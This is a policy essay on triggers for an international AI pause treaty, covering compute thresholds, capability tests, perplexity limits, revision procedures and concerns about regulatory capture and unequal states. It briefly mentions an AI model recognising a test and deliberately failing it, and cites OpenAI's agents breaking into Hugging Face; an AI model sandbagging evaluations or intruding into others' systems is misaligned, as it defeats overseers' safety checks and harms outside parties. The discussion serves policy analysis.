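Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates this effect by combining the trend in models' capability scores with data on their training compute, then working out statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. After *t* years, a developer could match it with

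10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ FLOP.

This falls to 10²⁵ when *t* = log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.29 years, so a new model as capable as today's could fall below PauseAI's threshold in a little over 15 months. It would fall below the 10²⁴ threshold after about 31 months, and below the lowest threshold in the table after almost six and a half years. The sixfold estimate is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 25 months at threefold a year and 12 months at tenfold.

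If this rate held for as long as the START negotiations lasted, efficiency would improve about ten-millionfold. The rate is unlikely to hold that long, but even after three years of talks, the number proposed at the start would be wrong by a factor of about 200, and states might still need to ratify the agreement.

The calculation holds ability fixed, but the leading companies keep raising it. Their newest models may well stay above the threshold because they use the efficiency gains for larger or better runs, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Models with last year's frontier ability fall below the threshold, and many more developers can build them. If the worry is loss of control of the most advanced systems, an outdated threshold might still catch the right projects for years. But the gap matters a great deal if the worry is help with building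 weapons, because that help remains dangerous after a better model comes out.

backslashN draws a worrying conclusion for one group of proposals. Some plans would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors watch every computer cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem by restricting some research as well as training, which would slow the decay itself. That is a much heavier burden than a threshold, and it shows where the argument about stale numbers can lead someone who still wants a treaty. Any fixed number also invites developers to stay just below it.

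### Tests that say more when a model fails them

A trigger based on ability would not rely on compute as a proxy. Testers would check directly whether a model can, say, carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon, and their findings would determine whether the pause takes effect.

A small change in a prompt's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability or every way of using it. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

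Luca Righetti, who has written on dangerous-capability tests, adds that a pass is harder to interpret than a fail. A model "passes" by showing the dangerous skill, which is the result that ought to trigger a pause. A model that fails probably doesn't pose that danger, because it could not manage even a simplified version of the task. But a model that passes may still be harmless in practice. For example, it may answer difficult questions about biology without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

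Suppose that 5% of the models that reach the institutes are dangerous, that the test detects 90% of those, and that it wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

- 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them
- 950 are safe, and the test flags 95 of them
- the institutes see 140 alarms, of which 45, or 32%, are real

About two thirds of the alarms would be false, even with a test that most people would call accurate, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. The other 860 models get a clean result and only five of them are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.6%. These figures illustrate Righetti's asymmetry. A treaty that required a pause at every alarm would stop about two safe projects for each dangerous one, and its signatories might soon leave.

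Righetti's remedy is to make the tests harder. Testers should start from the evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public to accept something as drastic as a pause, then work backwards to a practical test. The hypothetical example is a randomised trial in which people without training try to make a bioweapon, some of them with the model's help. Suppose a harder test of this kind wrongly flags only 1% of safe models but also detects fewer of the dangerous ones, say 70%. It would raise about 45 alarms, nearly 80% of them real, but miss 15 dangerous models instead of five. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless pause, and states disagree about that. A full trial would also take time, which is a drawback if efficiency is improving sixfold a year.

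Miotti and Wasil would avoid the problem by requiring developers to give positive evidence that a model is safe, ideally by showing that they understand how it reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can show such understanding at present and that broader risk assessments may have to be used instead.

Righetti's view that a failed test is reassuring also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognises a test could deliberately fail it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become better at recognising tests and current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable.

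### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki suggested a measure that lies somewhere between compute and ability. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

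A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Lower is better.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better prediction is the main source of new and surprising abilities, so developers should agree on a "common limit" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that at the end of the month OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limits with safeguards before each step.

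This proposal is for companies, but states could copy it. Unlike Barten's treaty, it has a condition for moving on that everyone would know before the halt began. Compute thresholds weaken as training becomes more efficient, but a developer who reached the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute would still hit this limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute for this reason.

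Models can still reach a perplexity limit sooner than its drafters expect. OpenAI published scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that the models had not seen in training. From a trend fitted to these scores, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between roughly 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. A model family would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the old rate, and would take less than seven weeks at the new one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test set is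 small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

The main criticism is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years.

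Kaplan makes the same objection and adds two more. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend their time at the limit finding better training methods to use once it lifts. Even so, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and wants to work on shared measures.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could game the measure. In their extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be very capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur. Auditors would catch that trick by reading the code and the training data, and could train the model a little further to bring out abilities that a company had hidden.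 It would be harder to judge a company that started training its models to predict several tokens at once, because its scores might no longer be comparable and it might have had good scientific reasons for the change.

Comparing companies is also a problem because Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). If two models each have a total prediction error of 12 units on a passage, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.75. The second looks closer to the limit although it predicts the text no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it would not be hard. Manheim thought that OpenAI should not have left others to explain why its rule needed adjusting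 to be fair.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They think an outside body could build a shared test set fairly easily, and that a flawed standard which the companies keep revising would be better than none. Their greatest doubt is whether the limit would last, because they find it plausible that reinforcement learning on existing base models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without breaching it.

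### Negotiating before the details are settled

Manheim also argues that uncertainty about exactly what a treaty would contain is a poor reason to wait, because states that share a clear goal usually work out the rules while they negotiate. The main example is nuclear arms control. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 tried to put all nuclear weapons under international control at once and failed. But most people wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so states later concluded separate agreements on testing (1963), proliferation (1968) and strategic arms (1972 and later). By contrast, states agreed in 2021 that they needed a pandemic treaty but not on what it should achieve, and Manheim considers the resulting commitments close to empty.

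The examples support starting negotiations more than they support signing a treaty. Governments do not yet clearly share Manheim's goal that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe, and the dispute over whether the danger is real is partly a dispute about that goal. The nuclear precedent was also slow, with seventeen years between the Baruch Plan and the first test ban. Manheim admits that the world was lucky that nuclear weapons developed slowly in their first two decades, but answers that delay is worse, because states that wait until they must act immediately will have no time to explore the details.

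A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves states to specify them later in separate agreements called protocols. The best-known example is the United Nations convention on climate change. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine whether this form would suit AI. In Scholefield and colleagues' summary, they argue that it allows firm duties where states have the political will and technical knowledge, and looser ones elsewhere. To keep the convention from being too vague, Villalobos and Maas would start by listing the intended protocols, setting deadlines for negotiating them, and establishing a verification system and an institution to run it.

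States signed the climate convention in 1992 and adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, in 1997, but the protocol only came into force in 2005. If the trigger for an AI pause were similarly left to a protocol, states could spend years with a convention that commits them to very little.

Thresholds can be updated more quickly if a designated body can change them without a new treaty. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wrote a detailed study of compute thresholds, recommend revising them as often as every couple of months. The EU's AI Act already gives this task to the EU's AI Office, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give it to the AI safety institutes.

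The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments will accept something like this. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through a procedure called adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, with no new ratification.

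If AI efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that officials review every six months drifts by a factor of about 2.5 between reviews, and one they review yearly drifts by a factor of six. A yearly meeting followed by six months' notice allows drift by a factor of about 15. If the drift is predictable, states could plan for it by setting the threshold lower than they think necessary by the same factor. They would then inspect many more models than they need to, and the margin would still be too small if progress sped up.

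The Montreal precedent is less useful when the type of measure itself becomes outdated. Adding a new chemical to the protocol usually takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The equivalent in AI would be switching from measuring training compute to testing for a dangerous ability, or adding a limit on reinforcement learning. Such changes are likely because much recent progress has come from outside pretraining. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let the institutes add other measures themselves. This is sensible, but states would have to accept duties that nobody has yet described, and some legislatures may refuse.

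Lawyers can draft such clauses before the science of testing is finished. A treaty can set voting rules and notice periods, and choose a body to revise the trigger's numbers, before anyone knows what those numbers should be. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, think the warnings from the heads of AI companies call for urgent international legal efforts.

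### Which triggers survive

A fixed compute threshold should not trigger a pause. It would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to stop, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders may not know how much compute a model took. The threshold can still be used to decide which models the institutes inspect, provided someone revises it at least yearly. A mistake then leads to an unnecessary inspection or leaves a gap until the next review.

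Tests of ability can support a pause if one alarm is not enough to start it. Suppose the first alarm led to a short, fixed-length hold while a different team ran a second test with the same error rates as in the earlier example. Of the 140 models flagged the first time, about 50 would be flagged again, and around 80% of those would be dangerous. However, the two tests together would miss nine or ten of the 50 dangerous models, compared with five for the first test alone. The improvement also depends on the tests making different mistakes. If both use similar questions, or the model recognises both as tests, the second adds little.

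Perplexity is too narrow to be the only trigger, because a company could comply fully and still build a much more capable model through reinforcement learning. It would be useful as a warning that the institutes should test sooner, especially since it reflects efficiency gains that compute thresholds miss.

The trigger closest to what Barten fears would be based on how much AI contributes to building its successors. Besides its estimate of AI's share in its research, Anthropic has published figures on how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. The company expects these figures to change if developers coordinated on the pace of development. The figures now depend too much on one company's methods to carry legal consequences, but outside evaluators working inside several companies could make them comparable.

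None of these measures shows when a pause should end. Commenting on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that people are unlikely to find a way soon. States that sign a conditional treaty now would therefore be agreeing to a pause whose length they cannot estimate, and a government could reasonably hesitate to do that even if it trusted the trigger.

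## Protection of leading companies and countries

Someone who fully trusts a conditional treaty's trigger could still object that the treaty's rules, though justified on safety grounds, would protect whichever companies and countries are ahead when states sign.

A treaty could protect leading companies and countries in three ways. Audits and reports cost about the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small firms more. Governments depend on expert advice, which lets established companies shape the rules to their own advantage (regulatory capture). And a freeze on development could preserve the ranking of companies and countries on the day it starts. Each problem needs its own remedy. For instance, exempting small firms doesn't prevent regulatory capture, and a treaty that no company had influenced could still preserve the existing ranking.

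### What a $20 million audit costs

An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that early rules for a new technology may entrench the companies best able to comply. Newcomers then enter the market late or not at all, which gives the large firms less reason to try ideas that would disrupt their own business.

Suppose that tests, security audits and reports cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with $100 million. If both companies would otherwise keep 15% of their revenue as profit, the large one's profit barely changes, while the small one loses $5 million a year.

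An exemption for smaller companies changes this result. A bill in the United States Congress singles out frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). If companies below that threshold are exempt, the $100 million company pays nothing, and the heaviest burden, 4%, falls on a company just above the threshold. That is still 100 times the leader's burden, so the exemption protects startups better than it protects the medium-sized challengers most likely to threaten the leader.

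The line also gives companies a reason to stay below it. A firm with a 20% profit margin earns about $100 million just under the line and $80 million just over it, and its revenue has to reach $600 million before its profit returns to $100 million. French labour laws that start to apply at 50 employees have a similar effect. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) showed that an unusually large number of French firms stop just short of 50. Lawmakers could soften the jump by phasing the duties in. The Institute for Law & AI, in comments on a Californian policy report, defends thresholds even though they are arbitrary. It points out that a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66, and that thresholds help to keep rules narrow and proportionate.

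Because the Conditional AI Safety Treaty selects models by training compute, a small company with a large model would get no exemption. How many small companies that affects depends on the number. As a rough guide, suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour:

cost of a training run = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold | $20 million compared with that cost |
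|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | $1,400 | 14,400 times |
| 10²³ | $140,000 | 144 times |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 14 times |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 1.4 times |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | about a seventh |

These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but the differences between the rows are too large for that to matter much. At 10²⁶, compliance adds modestly to the cost of a very expensive project. At 10²¹, the lowest threshold anyone has proposed for a treaty, a university department could afford the training but not the audit.

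Using a compute threshold to exempt small developers conflicts with the need to keep lowering that threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and the threshold falls to match, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would cover runs costing about $23 million after one year and under $4 million after two. The exemption can therefore last only as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, but it would exempt a startup or government laboratory that built a dangerous model before selling anything.

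States can reduce the cost to companies. Scholefield and colleagues propose that public institutes carry out the deepest tests, so taxpayers could bear part of the expense, and they cite a proposal for accredited private auditors to compete to do the other tests. States could also charge fees in proportion to revenue. At the large company's rate of 0.04%, the small company would pay $40,000.

A treaty might even help small firms if the alternative is a patchwork of national laws. The legal blog Notice & Comment warns that audit rules in one American state, reporting duties in another and a new regulator in a third may each look harmless but together paralyse a startup. If five governments each required a $20 million audit, a company selling in all five would pay $100 million. It would pay only $20 million if the institutes accepted one another's results, as the treaty intends. This saving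 depends on governments replacing their own rules with the treaty's, which they may not do.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI companies

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is the best-known account of how good intentions and private profit combine in regulation. Its title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. The Baptists made the laws respectable, and politicians could please both groups by backing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the idea a crude theory, though by then other scholars had used it to explain antitrust policy and the North American trade agreement.

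The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory explains why some rules pass, but it does not show that those rules are bad. Closing bars on Sundays might reduce drunkenness even if it also enriches bootleggers. The theory does suggest looking closely at a rule's wording, because companies that want protection will push for the version that restricts their competitors most.

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who would profit if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. He argued that large companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can, but should not get a government-protected cartel. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen repeated the comparison in a podcast interview the next month, using Prohibition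 as the example. LeCun similarly charges that talk of danger is meant to outlaw open models.

Andreessen's main precedent is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a reform that supporters presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then became bigger. But the crisis also made them bigger, because they took over failing rivals, so it is unclear how much of their growth the reform caused. Andreessen also has a commercial interest, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups, which barriers to entry would hurt.

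Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, directed the accusation at company heads personally in a podcast interview reported in January 2026. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) quotes him as saying that those who ask governments for more regulation have "clearly deeply conflicted" intentions, and that no company should ask for it. They do have a conflict of interest, but so does Huang, because Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train and run AI and would probably sell fewer of them if training slowed down.

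### The dispute of September 2026

When Amodei proposed pacing the frontier on 12 September 2026, Anthropic was the main advocate of new rules and, by many accounts, the leading company. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, supported the proposal within days. Amodei had expected to be accused of regulatory capture, and wrote that Anthropic had already faced that accusation for advocating regulation.

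David Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, made the charge in detail in an article. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic because it would require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter introducing the article, Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

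A law that requires safety practices a leading company already follows can be seen as favoring that company or as removing a disadvantage it faces. If Anthropic already spends $20 million a year on safety audits and its rivals spend nothing, a law requiring audits adds $20 million to the rivals' costs and nothing to Anthropic's. That looks like a leader raising its rivals' costs. But without the law, Anthropic carries a cost that its rivals escape, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Both descriptions fit the same law, so whether it is fair depends on whether the audits make AI safer, not on how it affects competition.

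Karpf's argument about the embedded evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because the state requires their presence and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. Evaluators paid as well as the staff would depend on the same investors. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

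Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says more bluntly that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Suspicion about evaluators also concerns their ties to companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for a larger and more diverse group of evaluators. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, describes this as a tacit criticism of Anthropic for favouring organisations with which it has close links. Kitson also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a joint standards body. If governments later copied that body's standards into a treaty, three of the leading companies would have written much of it.

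Karpf objects to companies regulating themselves, and that objection does not apply to a treaty that states enforce. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. A company could not fire the treaty's public institutes, but pay would remain a problem because civil servants rarely earn what AI companies offer. American lawmakers faced a similar problem with auditors after Enron. In 2002 they created a board to oversee auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies, and made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the company they had audited. A treaty could adopt both measures.

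Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated approach altogether in a post on 15 September. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as writing that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" to train safely. He argued that the incentive comes partly from legal liability and partly from customers, who will not want agents that ignore their instructions. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its own AI agent, Muse, by several months for safety reasons without asking anyone else to wait. He also thinks companies should use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he still held this position later in the month.

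On the day of Zuckerberg's post, Huang told a conference that companies should stop and fix a product if it is unsafe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Customers do punish products that fail to do what they ask, but that incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Liability can cover harm to outsiders, but it works slowly. Kitson notes that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) dates much of that conduct to the 2010s. A court can order compensation years after harm of this kind, but not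 after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the court itself.

Meta also has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) describes Zuckerberg as trying to keep Meta from being hindered while it catches up with its competitors. But Musk's company was also behind, and Musk supported Amodei, so being behind does not explain much about which side someone takes. One can find a motive for every position in this dispute, so the motives are weak evidence about what the rules would do.

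The leading companies might share a commercial motive for slowing down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions in a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If three rivals each spend $10 billion a year to keep up with one another and the ranking stays the same, an agreement to slow down saves them $30 billion. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the speed limit in November. The rise is consistent with investors expecting to benefit from a slower race, although one morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence.

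### Evidence from other regulated markets

The claim that regulation entrenches large firms is hard to test. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, offers one of the better tests because it took effect across the EU on a single day in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

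Concentration here means the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two companies scores 5,000.

The overall rise had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. Critics who cite the 17% figure often leave this out. Opponents of a treaty could answer that the effect lasted where enforcement was most likely, and that AI developers under a treaty would face close enforcement from the start.

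Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect on new products in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR led about a third of the available apps to exit, and new app launches fell by half in the months after it took effect.

The GDPR is an imperfect comparison because it applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including small ones, while a high compute threshold would cover a few dozen developers at most. Even a modest legal cost may also stop someone from building an app at home, but it is less likely to stop a frontier developer that has already raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

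The American cement industry is closer to frontier AI in this respect, because it has few firms and its plants are expensive to build. Stephen Ryan studied it in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), using a model of how firms decide to enter, invest and leave. He estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made opening a plant considerably more expensive, causing a loss of at least $810 million, mainly to buyers of cement. He found that existing firms gained, because fewer competitors entered the market. An analysis that ignored entry would have concluded that they lost money. His figures leave out the benefits of cleaner air, just as an estimate of a treaty's effect on competition would leave out any catastrophe it prevented.

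Other evidence suggests that regulation in general does not keep newcomers out. In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok measured regulation by analysing the text of federal rules and matching it to industries. They found almost no connection between how heavily an industry was regulated and how much its number of startups had fallen. Rules that make it more expensive to enter an industry with few firms probably do keep newcomers out, and a treaty's audits would be among them unless states exempt or subsidise new entrants.

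### Whether a pause freezes the ranking

Advocates answer the third mechanism by pointing out that, under the 2025 treaty proposal, the company with the most capable model would probably have to stop first. Its competitors could continue until they built something equally dangerous, which would give them time to catch up.

Whether a pause protects the leader's advantage depends on what it limits. A cap on how capable models can be stops the leader but lets others catch up. A waiting period, such as the one Amodei proposes between finishing a model and using it to build the next, delays everyone equally. If one company is six months ahead of another and both must wait 90 days, it is still six months ahead afterwards, though it has had less chance to use its best model to extend the lead.

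The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would protect the leaders most, because it caps new training runs but not the use of existing models. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement could keep selling it, and no competitor could lawfully use as much compute to match it. At the sixfold rate, a competitor could match the old model within the limit after about two and a half years, or later if the draft's restrictions on research slowed progress in training methods.

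Smaller companies can catch up with the leader while the leading group becomes more entrenched. For example, three companies might hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, which gives a concentration index of 3,800. If the two smaller companies match the leader's model during a long pause and the shares even out, the index falls to about 3,330. A fourth company of equal size would have lowered it to 2,500, but it never entered because it could not afford the audits. The followers have caught up and the group of three is better protected than before, so both sides in this argument could cite the same market as evidence.

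A leader that loses its technical advantage can still keep a commercial one. At the September conference where Huang spoke, Amodei said that if AI development froze, companies would still be using only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. That is a good reason to think a pause would be affordable. It also means the company with the best model when the freeze began could use the pause to sign long contracts and build its model into customers' systems, and those customers might not switch when a rival caught up.

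Amodei's two essays partly conflict with the reply that followers will catch up. In the first, he says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. If so, followers would gain little. In the second, he acknowledges that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for the industry works better when the company is ahead. Even someone with entirely sincere motives would therefore want Anthropic to stay ahead, which is why Karpf can believe in Amodei's conscience without wanting him to set the pace.

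Several rival drafts exempt an international laboratory from the limit so that it can pool talent and develop advanced AI safely. But the laboratory would have a legal monopoly on AI above the limit, and whoever staffed and directed it would lead the field. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves out this exemption, which removes the most obvious reason for a company or country to try to capture the treaty. The omission also removes a benefit that might persuade other states to sign, since a shared laboratory would give them a stake in frontier research.

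### Two classes of state

Countries differ from companies because a government can refuse to sign a treaty whose terms it dislikes. The standard example of an unequal agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

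The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty all still have nuclear weapons. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the five has signed. Yet almost every country belongs to the 1968 treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Unequal terms do not necessarily prevent states from joining a treaty, but they cause resentment that lasts for decades.

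A conditional AI treaty would still divide states into two classes in practice, although its terms treat them more equally. It classifies models instead of countries, has no cut-off date, and places its strictest duty on whoever is ahead. A state with no frontier developer would have little to pause. But security rules may keep foreign institutes out of the deepest tests, so the United States and China would inspect the most powerful systems, and most other governments would have to trust their results. Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes for states without the money or expertise to run their own. These would help, but they would face the same limits on access.

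Countries without frontier developers also have reason to worry about future restrictions. A government that hopes to build an AI industry in ten years would be agreeing to limit that industry while American and Chinese companies keep the models and customers they already have. Staying outside may also be unattractive, because Trager and colleagues propose that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This gives others a strong incentive to join, but a small country might feel it had to choose between accepting rules it did not write and losing access to the technology. The agreement by Scher and colleagues makes the inequality explicit, since its council would begin with only the United States and China.

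China objected to Amodei's proposal. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

Amodei's essays gave Beijing material for the objection that his plan would protect the American lead. The September essay describes a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world, and the November essay calls for cooperation with China on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. From Beijing's perspective, that means agreeing to slow down alongside the United States while only the United States has free access to the best chips. The objection also serves China's interests, since China is behind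 and would like the controls to end. Donald Trump opposed the slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

The criticism applies to a plan that ties pacing to keeping one side ahead. It would be weaker against a treaty that set the same threshold, tests and pause for American and Chinese models. Such a treaty would still have to deal with the export controls. China may not accept a treaty that leaves them in place, and Washington may not agree to relax them. The hostile language has not ruled out practical cooperation. Amodei's November essay welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

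### What other countries would get in return

The usual answer to the charge of inequality is benefit sharing, giving states without frontier developers access to AI technology or the resources to use it. Scholefield and colleagues regard benefit sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for joining, but they include neither in the provisions listed for their own treaty. Those provisions would place obligations on countries such as Kenya and Indonesia without promising them anything in return.

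Some forms of sharing would also strengthen the leaders. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that leading states may support such sharing because it increases their share of the world market. Subsidised access to an American or Chinese model helps a hospital in a poor country but makes the hospital dependent on the supplier. Funding for computing centres and training would give the country more capacity of its own.

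Sharing more capable technology can also spread the danger the agreement was meant to contain. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. States could lower this risk by sharing access to tested models without sharing their parameters, though that again leaves the leading companies and countries in control.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer comes closer to a fair bargain between unequal states. It also created two classes of countries, but it favoured the poorer ones, giving them ten extra years to meet most of the early limits and a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the cost of switching to safer chemicals. An AI treaty could easily include a similar fund, but it could not safely give poorer countries extra time, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous wherever it is trained.

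## Restrictions on open models and research

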